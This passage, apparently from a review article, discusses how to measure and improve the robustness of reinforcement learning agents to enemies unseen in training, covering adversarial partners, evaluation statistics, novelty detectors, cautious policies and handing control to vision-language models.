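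The main cause was that the robots stopped moving. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map while the robot was on its way to the second box, and the robot froze for the rest of the episode. This is the closest result in these games to measured hesitation near another agent. But the human was harmless and had been present throughout training, so only its movements and positions were new.

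Some adversaries were also effective against robots they had not encountered in training. One robot's mean return fell by 6.05 points when it was paired with an adversary trained against a different robot. This suggests that separately trained policies can share a weakness, and that an attacker may not need access to the specific robot it targets.

The robots would have been safe if they had ignored the human's position, which had no bearing on their task. Training could have achieved this simply by shrinking the input weights for that position to zero, but Lim and Soh found that it didn't. The robots therefore kept responding to the human, including in places where they had hardly ever seen the human.

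The human that moved at random left most of its area unexplored, because steps in opposite directions often cancelled out. Lim and Soh trained new robots beside a human with a "natural walk", which picked a random direction and kept to it for 5 to 15 steps. On open ground, a random walk of 500 steps would typically end about 18 step lengths from its start, and a natural walk about 74. The robots trained beside the natural walker had therefore seen the human in many more places.

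These robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points beside every adversary in the test, so the freezing had practically disappeared. They still used the human's position, since the weights for it stayed well above zero. Lim and Soh suspect that the robots learned to respond correctly because their training covered more of the possible positions, but this explanation hasn't been tested.

Training beside a randomly moving agent therefore helped only when the agent moved enough. It is unclear from the paper whether Lim and Soh trained new adversaries against the new robots or reused the old ones. If they reused them, the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because in Go only newly trained adversaries exposed the weaknesses that remained.

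## How should robustness to an unseen enemy be measured?

A new enemy can lower an agent's score both because it makes the game harder and because the agent hasn't learned to deal with it, as in CrafterOOD. The enemy's unfamiliar appearance may also disrupt the policy before the enemy does any damage. Separating these causes requires four conditions, shown here with invented scores.

| Who plays | Game | Invented average score |
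|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, trained without zombies | Original game | 20 |
| The same frozen policy | Game with a harmless creature that looks and moves like a zombie | 17 |
| The same frozen policy | Game with real zombies | 8 |
| Retrained reference agent | Game with real zombies | 14 |

The reference agent trains for as long as the first agent, but with zombies present. The first agent's frozen policy gets no practice with them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this lack of practice to distinguish zero-shot tests from transfer learning and meta-learning, which usually allow an agent several episodes in the changed environment. If the agent has a memory, the tester should also clear it between episodes so that the agent can't carry over what it learned about zombies.

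The frozen policy's score falls 12 points, from 20 to 8, when real zombies appear. The reference agent scores 14 in the same game, so 6 of those points reflect a harder game. The other 6 reflect a lack of robustness, because an agent of this design could have learned to avoid losing them. The frozen policy also loses 3 points when the harmless creature appears, so the unfamiliar sight alone lowers its score.

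### Why the parts need not add up neatly

The two 6-point figures add up to 12 by construction, but the 3 points lost from seeing the creature are not part of either one. Suppose the agent stops for ten steps whenever the creature comes into view. Near a harmless creature, the pause only wastes time, but near a real zombie it may kill the agent and so lose it far more than 3 points. The loss could also be smaller than 3 points, because an agent that dies early has fewer steps left to waste.

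The even split of the 12-point drop also depends on how well the reference agent has learned. If longer training raised its score from 14 to 16, the harder game would account for 4 points and the lack of robustness for 8. The reference agent may also have learned less about the rest of the game because it spent part of its training on zombies. Testers can check this by having it play the original game. If it scores 18 there instead of 20, the zombies account for only 4 of the 6 points attributed to the harder game, and the other 2 come from weaker play in general.

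The loss from a harder game can be negative. In Crafter, defeating a zombie is an achievement, so a reference agent could score more than 20 by hunting zombies. Similarly, in Pong, agents trained against the lazy opponent scored slightly higher than agents trained and tested in the ordinary game.

### A creature that only looks dangerous

The harmless creature is the least common of the four conditions, and the hardest to build properly. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, worked out what a purely visual test requires. Their platform game lets a tester change the background, the lighting, the player's appearance or moving distractions, while the rules and rewards stay fixed. They write the return of a policy π under a visual setting ξ as

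J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M),

where M is the underlying game and π_ξ gives the probability of each action in each true state, once the game has drawn that state in the new style. Any change in return must therefore come from the agent acting differently. The proof covers policies without memory.

A harmless zombie meets this condition only if it affects nothing in the game. If it blocks the agent's path, the obstruction may account for some of the 3 lost points. A tester could isolate the effect of seeing the zombie by letting the agent walk through it. But real zombies block the way, so a solid one is better if the tester wants damage to be the only difference between the harmless game and the real one.

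Cherepanov and colleagues found that new backgrounds and image filters often made a PPO agent fail, while changing the player character's appearance did comparatively little harm. In several tests the agents kept moving forward but no longer completed the task, so a score that rewards forward movement would have hidden much of the failure.

### What to count

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
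|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | Average return in the original game minus average return with the enemy | Includes the extra difficulty of the game |
| Survival rate | Share of episodes in which the agent is alive at the end | Depends on how often the agent meets the enemy |
| Task success | Share of episodes in which the agent completes its task | An agent can succeed and then die |
| Damage per encounter | Health lost to the enemy, divided by the number of encounters | Many light hits and a few deaths can give the same average |
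| Time to first response | Steps before the agent reacts, as in the measures of hesitation | An agent that dies first has no response time |

The definition of the generalisation gap comes from *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the survey cited earlier. In the invented example, the gap is 12. A small gap can mean that an agent is robust, or that it performs poorly even without the new enemy. An agent that scores 3 without zombies and 2 with them has a gap of only 1, so testers should always report both scores along with the gap.

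Survival and task success reveal different failures. An agent that hides in a shelter for the whole episode survives without collecting any wood, while another may collect the wood and die on the way back. A useful measure is the share of episodes in which the agent survives and completes the task.

To measure damage per encounter, a tester has to decide when an encounter starts and ends. In Crafter, it could start when a zombie comes within four cells and end when the zombie dies or has stayed farther away than that for 20 steps. The damage should include only health lost to the zombie, not to hunger or thirst. The spread matters as much as the average, because an average of 2 points per encounter could mean that every zombie takes 2 points, or that two in nine zombies take all 9 of the agent's health points and the rest take none. The agent often dies in a single encounter only in the second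 case.

If a tester drops every encounter in which the agent died before responding, the agent's average response time improves with each death. The share of encounters in which the agent responds within, say, three steps avoids this problem, because a death without a response counts as a failure.

Counting in game steps also assumes that the agent decides within one step. This is usually safe for a small policy network, but a large model may take longer, and a zombie would keep moving in the meantime unless the tester programmed it to wait. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which the language model GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of 100 small games when the game paused while the model computed its move, but only 9% in real time.

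### Why the number of encounters matters

Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of dying in each encounter with a zombie, and the encounters are independent. Its chance of surviving n of them is

S(n) = (1 − 0.10)^n.

| Encounters | Survival at 10% risk each | Survival at 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |

A risk that looks modest in a short test therefore kills about two in three agents over ten encounters. Two studies can also report very different survival rates for equally capable agents just because one used longer episodes or more zombies.

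The survival rate per episode can rank an agent that handles zombies badly above one that handles them well. Suppose one agent rarely leaves its shelter, meets two zombies per episode and dies in 20% of encounters. It survives 64% of episodes. A second agent explores, meets ten zombies per episode and dies in only 10% of encounters, yet it survives just 35% of episodes. Avoiding zombies and surviving encounters with them are both useful skills, so a tester should report the number of encounters per episode as well as the risk of death in each.

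Encounters in Crafter aren't independent, because an agent that leaves a fight with 2 health points starts the next one in greater danger. One solution is to start every test with full health and a single enemy at a fixed distance. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) includes a similar Craftax task that places one zombie four to eight cells from the player, counting horizontal and vertical steps. The task is meant for training, but the same code could set up a test. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that complete games are poor tools for isolating a single problem, and describes MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack, in which a few lines of text specify the monsters in a level.

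Placing the enemy keeps exposure constant, but the agent then gets no credit for avoiding an encounter. A full test would run both this version and one in which the agent can avoid the enemy.

### Starting close to failure

Dangerous moments may be rare in an episode, even when the enemy is nearby. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for these moments automatically and starts the agent there. The researchers tested deep Q-learning agents in Super Mario Bros., a platform game in which the player runs to the right, avoiding enemies and gaps.

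The method begins with a search program that plays the level without any learning. It tries one action after another, and whenever Mario loses a life, it backs up to an earlier state and tries something else. Eventually it finds a path to the end of the level. The states on this path that the program backed up to are called boundary states. From each of them, at least one action leads to a dead end and another leads to the goal.

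The researchers then replayed the recorded actions up to a boundary state and handed control to the trained agent for 40 steps. The agent failed if it lost a life within those steps. They ran each test ten times. They also tested starting points slightly before and after the boundary states, which exposed failures that the simpler tests had missed.

Every agent failed some of the tests, even though all had trained on the level. An agent with a large set of actions failed about 38% of the simple tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. The search program used only those running and jumping actions to find its path, which may have favoured the second agent. On the game's second level, even that agent failed almost every time from several of the boundary states.

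These percentages are better suited to comparing agents and finding particular weaknesses. They don't estimate how often the agents die in ordinary play, because the tests start at moments chosen for their danger, some of which an agent might never reach. The agents had also faced Mario's enemies in training, so the study measured robustness to dangerous positions rather than to a new enemy.

Adapting the method to an unseen enemy would be fairly simple. In Crafter, a tester could add zombies to the world, run the search, and keep the states from which the agent can still escape, such as one with a zombie two cells away and 3 health points left. A death in a state with no escape is not evidence against the policy. The search also gives a rough check on difficulty without training a reference agent. It tends to underestimate the difficulty, because the search program can try again after every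 death, whereas the agent gets one attempt and sees only part of the map.

The study also gives a formula for how many attempts a tester needs to see a rare event. If the event has probability p, the number of attempts that gives a chance c of seeing it at least once is

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

If an agent has a 10% risk of dying in each encounter with the new enemy, a test needs 22 encounters to have a 90% chance of including at least one death. Five encounters without a death are poor evidence of safety, since the same agent would survive all five 59% of the time.

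Agents that earned more reward tended to be safer in these tests, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure rate. But among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the least reward.

### Many episodes cannot replace many training runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences between training runs to causes such as random initial weights, exploration and the order in which an agent revisits stored experience. It calls a result from a single training seed an "anecdote". Running that one agent for a million episodes measures its behaviour very precisely, but gives almost no information about the next agent trained the same way.

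If a tester trains n agents and runs each for m episodes, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√(σ_seed² / n + σ_episode² / (n × m)),

where σ_seed is the spread between agents and σ_episode is the spread between one agent's episodes. Take invented spreads of 3 and 6 points. With three agents and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error is about 1.7 points. With thirty agents and 100 episodes each, it is about 0.6, although the total number of test episodes is the same.

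Testers can measure the effect of a new enemy more precisely with a small number of agents by comparing each agent's scores with and without that enemy. Suppose three agents score 24, 20 and 16 in the original game, and 12, 8 and 4 with zombies. Their scores vary widely, but each agent loses 12 points. This method doesn't work as well for comparisons with the reference agent, because it is a separate network with its own training.

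*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs its methods by training each one with the same 50 seeds and averaging the differences seed by seed. It also shows how to report an outcome that never happens. When none of the 50 seeds produced an agent that reached a later phase of the task in most test episodes, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed would do so still ran from 0% to 7.1%. With only five seeds, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 43%, so even if five agents never survive a new enemy, an agent trained with another seed could plausibly survive it.

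Researchers disagree on how many seeds are enough. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained 100 agents per method on each of 26 Atari games, then checked what smaller samples would have shown. For studies with 3 to 10 runs, they recommend bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the existing results. But they found that these intervals were too narrow with three runs, and that a reliable median across the games needed 50 to 100 runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, says bootstrap intervals can't be trusted with fewer than about 100 seeds per method and environment.

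The number of agents needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the loss from a new enemy is 12 points and varies between agents by about 3, five agents are enough to show that it is real. But if the true scores of two remedies differ by only 1 point, with a spread of 3 points, each remedy would need about 72 agents for the difference to be twice its standard error. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example with five seeds per group, where the 95% interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. That interval is enough to suggest which group did better, but it is too wide to show by how much.

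Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, the same middle-half average used in the HackAtari results. It is risky for measuring survival. If one training run in five produces an agent that walks straight into zombies, the interquartile mean can exclude all of those agents. Their other suggestion, a plot of the share of runs that score above each possible value, includes them.

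*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores a policy by its worst result over several random layouts, so a bad policy can't get a high score from one lucky layout. However, the worst of 100 results will usually be lower than the worst of 10, so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same number of layouts.

Testing many enemies with several measures also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed. Testers should either choose one main measure in advance or correct for the number of comparisons.

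### Keeping the enemy unseen

Choosing which version of an agent to report by its score against an unseen enemy can inflate that score, even if the agent never trained against that enemy. Suppose a researcher saves ten versions of an agent during training, tests each against zombies and reports the best score. If all ten have a true average of 8, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points, the best will typically appear to score about 11. The extra 3 points come entirely from picking the highest score.

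Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect in published Atari results. Some studies had reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. A method called CURL, scored this way, appeared to beat an older method called DER. When the researchers scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

A tester can avoid this by using different enemies for different purposes. For example, they could train the agent with cows, choose settings using skeletons, and save zombies for a single final test. One enemy is also a small sample, because a policy that copes with a zombie may fail against an enemy that shoots. If a whole field keeps testing on the same unseen zombie, methods that happen to suit it will spread. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit in this way to the changes in HackAtari as it becomes popular.

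Pretraining makes it harder to be sure that an enemy is new to an agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* gives the example of SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. Its developers tested it in games they had left out of its action training, but its vision networks had already trained on images from some of them. Only Goat Simulator 3 had been left out of both. Similarly, an agent with a pretrained vision network may have seen thousands of pictures of zombies even if its training environment had none.

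### What current benchmarks leave out

The same survey sorts tests of generalisation by whether they hold back a map, a mode or a whole game from training. It has no separate category for a single new enemy. A new mode can involve new opponents, but it can also change the objectives, the difficulty or the rules. The survey argues that tests which change appearance, controls and rules separately can show where an improvement comes from, while tests that change them together show whether the parts still work in combination.

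| Benchmark | What changes in the test | What a test of a new enemy would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Levels | A kind of enemy kept out of training |
| KAGE-Bench | Appearance only | An enemy that does harm, and a reference agent trained with it |
| HackAtari | Colours, rules and existing enemies | A kind of enemy kept out of training, and a harmless copy of it |
| TABX | Strength of units, and terrain | A kind of unit kept out of training |

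Procgen is a set of games that generate their own levels. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a common protocol, training agents on 500 levels of each game and testing them on the full range of levels. As with new seeds in Crafter, this tests agents on new layouts with the same kinds of enemies.

HackAtari tests real changes in enemies, but its human scores can't replace a reference agent, because they don't show what an agent of the same design could have learned. Blüml and colleagues also run a random agent in both versions of each game and subtract its score, which accounts for changes in how many points a player gets by luck. The main results use three training seeds per method with 30 episodes each. That is enough to detect when an agent falls from a high score to zero, but not to rank methods that differ slightly.

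*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator with nine kinds of units and adjustable health, damage, terrain and opponent skill. Its study of zero-shot generalisation varies unit strength and terrain, and averages results over five seeds. It therefore tests stronger or weaker versions of enemies, not a new kind of enemy.

The simulator could probably run all four conditions with little extra work. A tester would keep one kind of unit out of training, then add it with its normal damage for the real test and with zero damage for the harmless one. Agents in TABX observe the specifications of every unit they can see. If these include damage, the tester would have to keep displaying the normal value for the harmless unit so that both versions look the same to the agent.

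## Can an agent respond to an unknown enemy without further training?

In the invented zombie test, the frozen policy lost 6 points that an agent trained with zombies would have kept. A designer can try to recover some of those points without training the policy on zombies, by adding software that detects an unfamiliar situation and changes what the agent does. The agent could act more cautiously, hand control to another model, or plan a new course of action. Handing over control requires an alarm to trigger it. Caution and planning can work without an alarm, but like most alarms, they rely on predictions by models trained only on the familiar game.

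### How a detector registers something new

A common kind of detector predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. One version trains several models on different random samples of the same familiar play, then measures how far apart their predictions are. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give this ensemble disagreement at step t as

z_t = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖²,

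where M is the number of models, ŝ_m is the next state that model m predicts, and s̄ is the average prediction. As a made-up example, suppose three models predict the agent's health after the next step. In an empty field they all predict 9, so the score is 0. With a zombie next to the agent they predict 9, 7 and 5, and the score rises to about 2.7.

The other version waits for the next state, s_{t+1}, and measures how wrong the prediction was:

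z_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²,

where ŝ runs over several random predictions from each model. Taking the smallest error suits a game that involves chance. A cow may wander in any of four directions, so a single prediction is often wrong, but one of twenty will probably be right. If training never contained a zombie, none of the predictions should contain one, and even the smallest error stays high.

Either score can fail to rise when a zombie appears. Ensemble disagreement depends on what training did to the weights for the unused zombie channel. If weight decay has shrunk them almost to zero in every model, the models' predictions match. If each model still has its own random weights, a zombie makes the predictions differ. The leftover weights that can disturb a policy would therefore be useful in a detector, although this is an inference from how the weights behave.

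Prediction error is less reliable at the edge of the view. Every move in Crafter can reveal a new row or column of cells that no model can predict, so errors there are normal. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the largest prediction error in a sample of ordinary play, so a zombie in a single edge cell might not set off the alarm until it had walked further into view.

One study tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander flown by a frozen deep Q-network. The nine disturbances included noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the craft moves. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Prediction error did best, averaging 0.87, while ensemble disagreement averaged 0.72. This ranking may not hold for zombies, because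 the lander has no enemies and the comparison used a single policy, with 20 disturbed flights per disturbance.

Some disturbances were hard for every detector to catch. When the craft's movement changed only while the main engine fired, the best AUROC was 0.64. A familiar-looking enemy that does harm only after the agent takes a particular action, such as a cow that fights back when hit, could be just as hard to detect.

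One detector in the study, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, looked good at first because its scores differed between early and late steps, even in normal flights. When the researchers compared disturbed steps only with normal steps at the same point in the flight, its AUROC was 0.54. A similar problem could arise in Crafter, where more zombies appear at night, when the image is also darker and noisier. A detector that seems to respond to zombies might be responding to darkness, so a tester should compare nights with zombies to nights without them.

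Simple detectors can work well. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only two statistics, which are an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong competing detectors, with roughly a 600th of the computation. However, an average over a long episode barely changes when a zombie is in view for a few steps, so a detector like this may be better at finding lasting changes than at warning of an attack.

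### Does the alarm come before contact?

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023; final version presented in 2025) measured how many steps pass between a change becoming observable and the alarm. Their agents used DreamerV2, which learns a world model. After training, the researchers altered the games with HackAtari and similar tools.

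Most detectors need a threshold, and it is hard to choose a good one without examples of the thing to be detected. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by comparing the world model's own estimates with one another. The model compresses each scene into a short code. It can estimate this code from its memory of the episode and the current image together, from either one alone, or from neither. The alarm sounds when

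D(both, memory) > D(both, neither) − D(both, image),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The left side is small in a familiar scene, because memory alone already gives nearly the right code. An unfamiliar object makes the left side grow and can make the right side shrink. With invented values, a familiar scene might give 1 on the left and 10 − 4 = 6 on the right, so there is no alarm. A new creature might change these to 8 and 10 − 5 = 5, and the alarm would sound.

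The table gives the average delay, in steps, for some of the researchers' tests. The second method compares the image the world model predicts with the one it reconstructs after receiving the real observation. The third method, RIQN, is older and compares each observation with samples from five prediction models. The researchers tuned both methods for each environment.

| Change | Method without a threshold | Error in predicted image | RIQN |
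|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 0.01 or less | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Freeway: cars recoloured | 0.01 or less | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 0.2 | 112 | 45 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys | 1.0 | 41 | 93 |
| Boxing: agent can use only one arm | 53 | 23 | 348 |
| Small maze: lava added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 or less |

None of these changes adds a moving enemy, and only lava adds a new danger. The method without a threshold was fast when the change was easy to see, but slow when the agent lost the use of an arm, which may not show until it tries to punch. A zombie is visible, so the method would probably be fast there too. However, a zombie fills only one of 63 cells in Crafter, which is a smaller visible change than recolouring the cars across the whole screen in Freeway.

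A zombie that enters a Crafter agent's view from the side can reach it in three steps. A one-step delay in detecting the zombie leaves the agent two steps to respond, and a 2.6-step delay leaves almost none. Waiting for the reward to fall would be worse, because Crafter subtracts reward only after the zombie has hit the agent. Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected reward as a signal partly because it may come too late for the agent to recover.

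A short detection delay means little if false alarms are common, since a detector that always signals an alarm would have no delay. In unchanged games, RIQN had false-alarm rates of 17% to 43% on Atari and 52% in the maze. The method without a threshold stayed at or below 1% in all of these games.

Even a 1% false alarm rate could be too high in a long game. If the rate is per step, which the paper leaves unclear, a Crafter episode of 10,000 steps could contain about 100 false alarms. If zombies were in view for 50 of those steps and the detector responded on 90% of the 50, there would be 45 real alarms, less than a third of the total. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false ones to about one per episode if they were independent from step to step, but it would also use up one of the three steps before contact.

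Gaps in training cause false alarms too. An agent that always crossed a maze from left to right never saw the back of the maze's door, so the world model treated that ordinary view as new. In a test with a disabled goal, the method without a threshold was 49% accurate, and its accuracy rose to 91% after the agent trained from both sides of the map.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the thing that triggered it is dangerous. The harmless creature from the four-way test would set it off as easily as a real zombie, and the agent would still need a sensible response.

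### Caution when the rewards are uncertain

An agent can choose actions that would turn out acceptably even if the unfamiliar thing is harmful. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to produce this behaviour without telling the agent which actions are safe. They trained many networks on the same experience to predict rewards. The networks made similar predictions in familiar situations but different ones in unfamiliar situations, because they had started with different weights. The researchers then treated each network as a possible reward function and searched for a policy that does well under the least favourable ones.

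The search, called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, repeats four steps:

1. Draw N of the reward networks.
2. Calculate how much reward the current policy would get under each.
3. Keep the k networks that give it the least.
4. Shift the policy slightly towards actions that do better under those k.

With k = 1 and N = 20, the policy is based on the worst of 20 possibilities, while with k = N it is based on the average. The researchers ran 100 rounds with up to 20 networks each, so they trained 2,000 networks.

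The driving test uses a small grid with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. The car can move up to three spaces per step, but the agent sees only two spaces ahead. It earns 1 point for each space forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed when it drives over an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they could also appear on the road. The agent had already encountered obstacles and their penalty, so the test presents a new combination of familiar elements rather than a new enemy.

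A made-up example shows how the method leads to caution. Suppose the car is moving at speed 3 towards an obstacle on the road. Eighteen of twenty networks predict that obstacles on the road are harmless, so driving on would earn 3 points. The other two have generalised from the ditches and predict 3 − 6 = −3 points. Changing lanes loses one space of progress, and all twenty networks predict that it would earn 2 points. The average prediction for driving on is 2.4, so an ordinary policy keeps going. The cautious policy uses the lowest prediction, −3, and changes lanes.

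In the test, the more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The policies that relied on the average almost always drove at full speed.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested entirely new objects, though in a labelling task without movement. The agent learned to label handwritten digits, earning 1 point for a correct label. An eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed it pictures of clothing. The most cautious version asked for help 89% of the time when they computed a separate policy for each picture, but only 29% of the time when one policy had to cover all the pictures. It asked for help on at most 2% of familiar digits.

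When the unfamiliar images were letters instead of clothing, and each picture had a separate policy, the most cautious version asked for help 68% of the time. It failed mostly on letters that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". For the same reason, an agent might not be cautious around a new enemy that resembles a cow. The method also needs enough familiar data. Networks trained on only 1% of the digit images hadn't learned that asking for help is always rewarded, and the caution disappeared.

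The method chooses to ask for help because all the networks predict the same reward for it. This preference for actions that were dependable in training could backfire with a zombie. Standing still was also dependable in a world without enemies, and if the networks all predict that it remains safe next to a zombie, the cautious choice is to stand there, where hesitating does the most harm. Slowing down worked on the road because the obstacles didn't chase the car, as a zombie would chase the agent.

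The researchers left only the rewards uncertain and gave the method the exact rules for how the changed world behaves, including how zombies move. This helps because the method can work out that standing still leads to contact, and some of the networks might give contact a low reward. Although the method gets no feedback about rewards, it computes a new policy for the changed world, so this isn't a zero-shot test.

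It also stores separate action probabilities for every state and evaluates each policy exactly. This is practical in a small grid but not in Crafter, which has far too many states. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest approximating the exact calculations, but they didn't test this.

### Handing over to a model that knows about zombies

The agent could also pass control to a model with broader knowledge. Dou and colleagues test this directly with their zombie task. In their system, DSADF, a planner based on GPT-4o splits each job into short steps. After training, a vision-language model grades the reinforcement learning agent on every action that earned it a reward, and the system stores the grades in a memory. The agent carries out a step if its grade for that step is high enough. Otherwise a smaller vision-language model, the helper, takes over.

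Under a second rule, the helper issues an emergency instruction when an object that isn't in the memory comes near the agent. The system carries out this instruction immediately.

The paper's appendix describes the test as hunting a cow "with unseen dangers", which it identifies as zombies. The task has the same six steps as the cow hunt in training, including finding a tree, making a wooden sword and attacking the cow. The plain agent scored zero on the test but completed the ordinary cow hunt in about 90% of runs, so the length of the task can't explain the failure by itself.

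The zombies don't fully explain the failures either, because the agent with the planner and no helper usually succeeded despite them. The planner's steps also earned that agent extra rewards during training, so the agents with and without the planner differed in their training as well as in having a plan. The paper doesn't separate these effects.

| Version, in the world with zombies | Success | Survival |
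|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Without the helper | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| Without the reinforcement learning agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Helper alone | 45.0% | 71.7% |
| Reinforcement learning agent alone | 0% | Not reported |

With zombies present, removing the helper cut success by about 17 percentage points and raised the share of runs in which the agent died from 6.7% to 21.2%. Removing it didn't affect success in the ordinary cow hunt, which suggests that the helper contributed mainly by dealing with the zombies. It didn't solve the problem completely, since the full system still succeeded less often with zombies present than in ordinary cow hunts, where it succeeded at least 97% of the time.

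The size of the benefit is uncertain. Dou and colleagues averaged 60 runs in their plots for familiar tasks. If they also used 60 here, the full system succeeded 50 times and the version without the helper 40 times. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about 2 to 32 points. However, the reported survival rate of 78.8% is impossible with 60 runs, because 47 survivors would give 78.3% and 48 would give 80%. The number of runs may have differed, or the figure may be a misprint.

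The paper contains other inconsistencies. One table gives the full system's time on the zombie task as 1,279.9 seconds, while others give 679.9. A table comparing different helpers labels the same three tasks 4, 5 and 6 instead of 5, 6 and 7. The main text and the appendix also number the familiar tasks differently, so the plain agent's success rate in the ordinary cow hunt could be 88% or 92%. The full system's 83.3% on the zombie task is the same in every table, but its times are much less trustworthy.

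It is also doubtful that the zombies were entirely new to the agent. Dou and colleagues pretrained it with two existing methods before the four training jobs, and they don't mention removing zombies from this stage. If the pretraining used standard Crafter, the agent had already encountered them.

Zombies were not new to the helper, which had been trained on large amounts of text and images. The emergency rule also relies on another pretrained network to describe what is in the image. If that network failed to recognise a creature, the creature might be left off the list of nearby objects, and the helper wouldn't take over. The test therefore shows that a helper can supply knowledge the policy lacks when the monster is of a kind familiar to the helper. An invented, unfamiliar-looking creature would be a harder test.

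GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. Speed could still be a problem, as it was for GPT-6 Astra in the small real-time games mentioned earlier. That test covered whole games rather than a brief hand-over, so it doesn't show how well a current model would handle the zombies. Crafter waits for each action, so a slow helper has time to answer. Without the reinforcement learning agent, DSADF took more than 7,000 seconds on the zombie task, so using the helper only when necessary also saves a lot of time.

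### Planning with familiar parts

An agent without a helper could try to work out a response for itself. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* tests this in the simplified Crafter described earlier. The agent must use its only killer block to let out the zombie-killing angels, although zombies, angels and killer blocks never appeared together in training.

The agent is a network with memory, paired with a separate world model. At the start of an episode, the agent receives an observation of the level and plays three simulated trials of 30 steps each from that starting point. In these trials, the agent chooses the actions and the world model predicts what follows, including the reward. The agent then gets one real trial of 30 steps.

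The agent's weights stay frozen during the test, but its memory carries over from each trial to the next. It can therefore try one strategy in the first simulated trial, another in the second, and use the better one in the real game. Nobody programs it to compare strategies this way. The Obelisk Team trained it only on the reward from the final trial, so failed experiments in the first three did not reduce its reward.

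They also chose training levels that encouraged the agent to use the simulated trials. At intervals they generated new levels at random, measured how much the agent's score improved between the first trial and the last, and kept the 10% with the largest improvement. To simplify training, they ran all four trials in the actual game. The agent used its world model to simulate three of the trials only in the final test.

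Each zombie that dies earns the agent 2 points, so letting the angels kill all four gives 8.0, which the Obelisk Team treat as the optimum. As training went on, the agent's reward in the real trial rose well above its reward in the first simulated trial, then levelled off far below 8.0. The simulated trials had clearly helped, but the agent didn't solve the task reliably.

To check that the imagined trials influenced the real one, the researchers changed the reward for a zombie killed by an angel only in the imagined trials. For this experiment, they used the actual game instead of the world model.

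| Reward per zombie killed by an angel, in the simulated trials | Agent opens the angels' door in the real trial |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

The agent evidently used what happened in the simulated trials. The 61% isn't necessarily a mistake, because freeing the angels still protects the agent from zombies even when the kills earn no points. The 25% is harder to justify, because four deaths at −4 each would subtract 16 points, so some of the agents probably opened the door out of habit from training.

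The agent's world model limited its performance most. When the agent ran its simulated trials in the actual game, it opened the correct door about 85% of the time, noticeably more often than with its own world model. The Obelisk Team tested the two parts of the world model separately. Compressing each scene into a short code reduced performance only slightly, so most of the loss came from predicting what would happen next.

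That prediction is also why the method requires every element to be familiar. Training included zombies with angels and zombies with killer blocks, so the world model could learn that zombies follow the agent, that touching them loses points and that angels kill them. The test only required it to combine these facts.

In the test, the agent also saw the problem before its first move. In Crafter, a zombie can walk into view halfway through an episode, and the agent would have to run a new set of simulated trials from that moment. Crafter advances only when the agent acts, so there would be time for this, but a real-time game would continue during the trials.

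The world model would have no experience of a wholly new enemy. It could learn from encounters during the test, but that would be further training. Until then, it might predict that a zombie stays where it is, like a stone. All three simulated trials would then look safe, and the agent would walk past the zombie, because neither its world model nor its policy would have learned about zombies.

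## How much does training help, before or after the enemy appears?

An agent whose world model and policy have learned nothing about zombies needs experience with zombies or with something similar enough. Designers can provide that experience before the test by training the agent against many kinds of enemies. They can also let the agent keep learning after the zombie appears, but that comes too late for the first encounter.

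### Randomising the enemies

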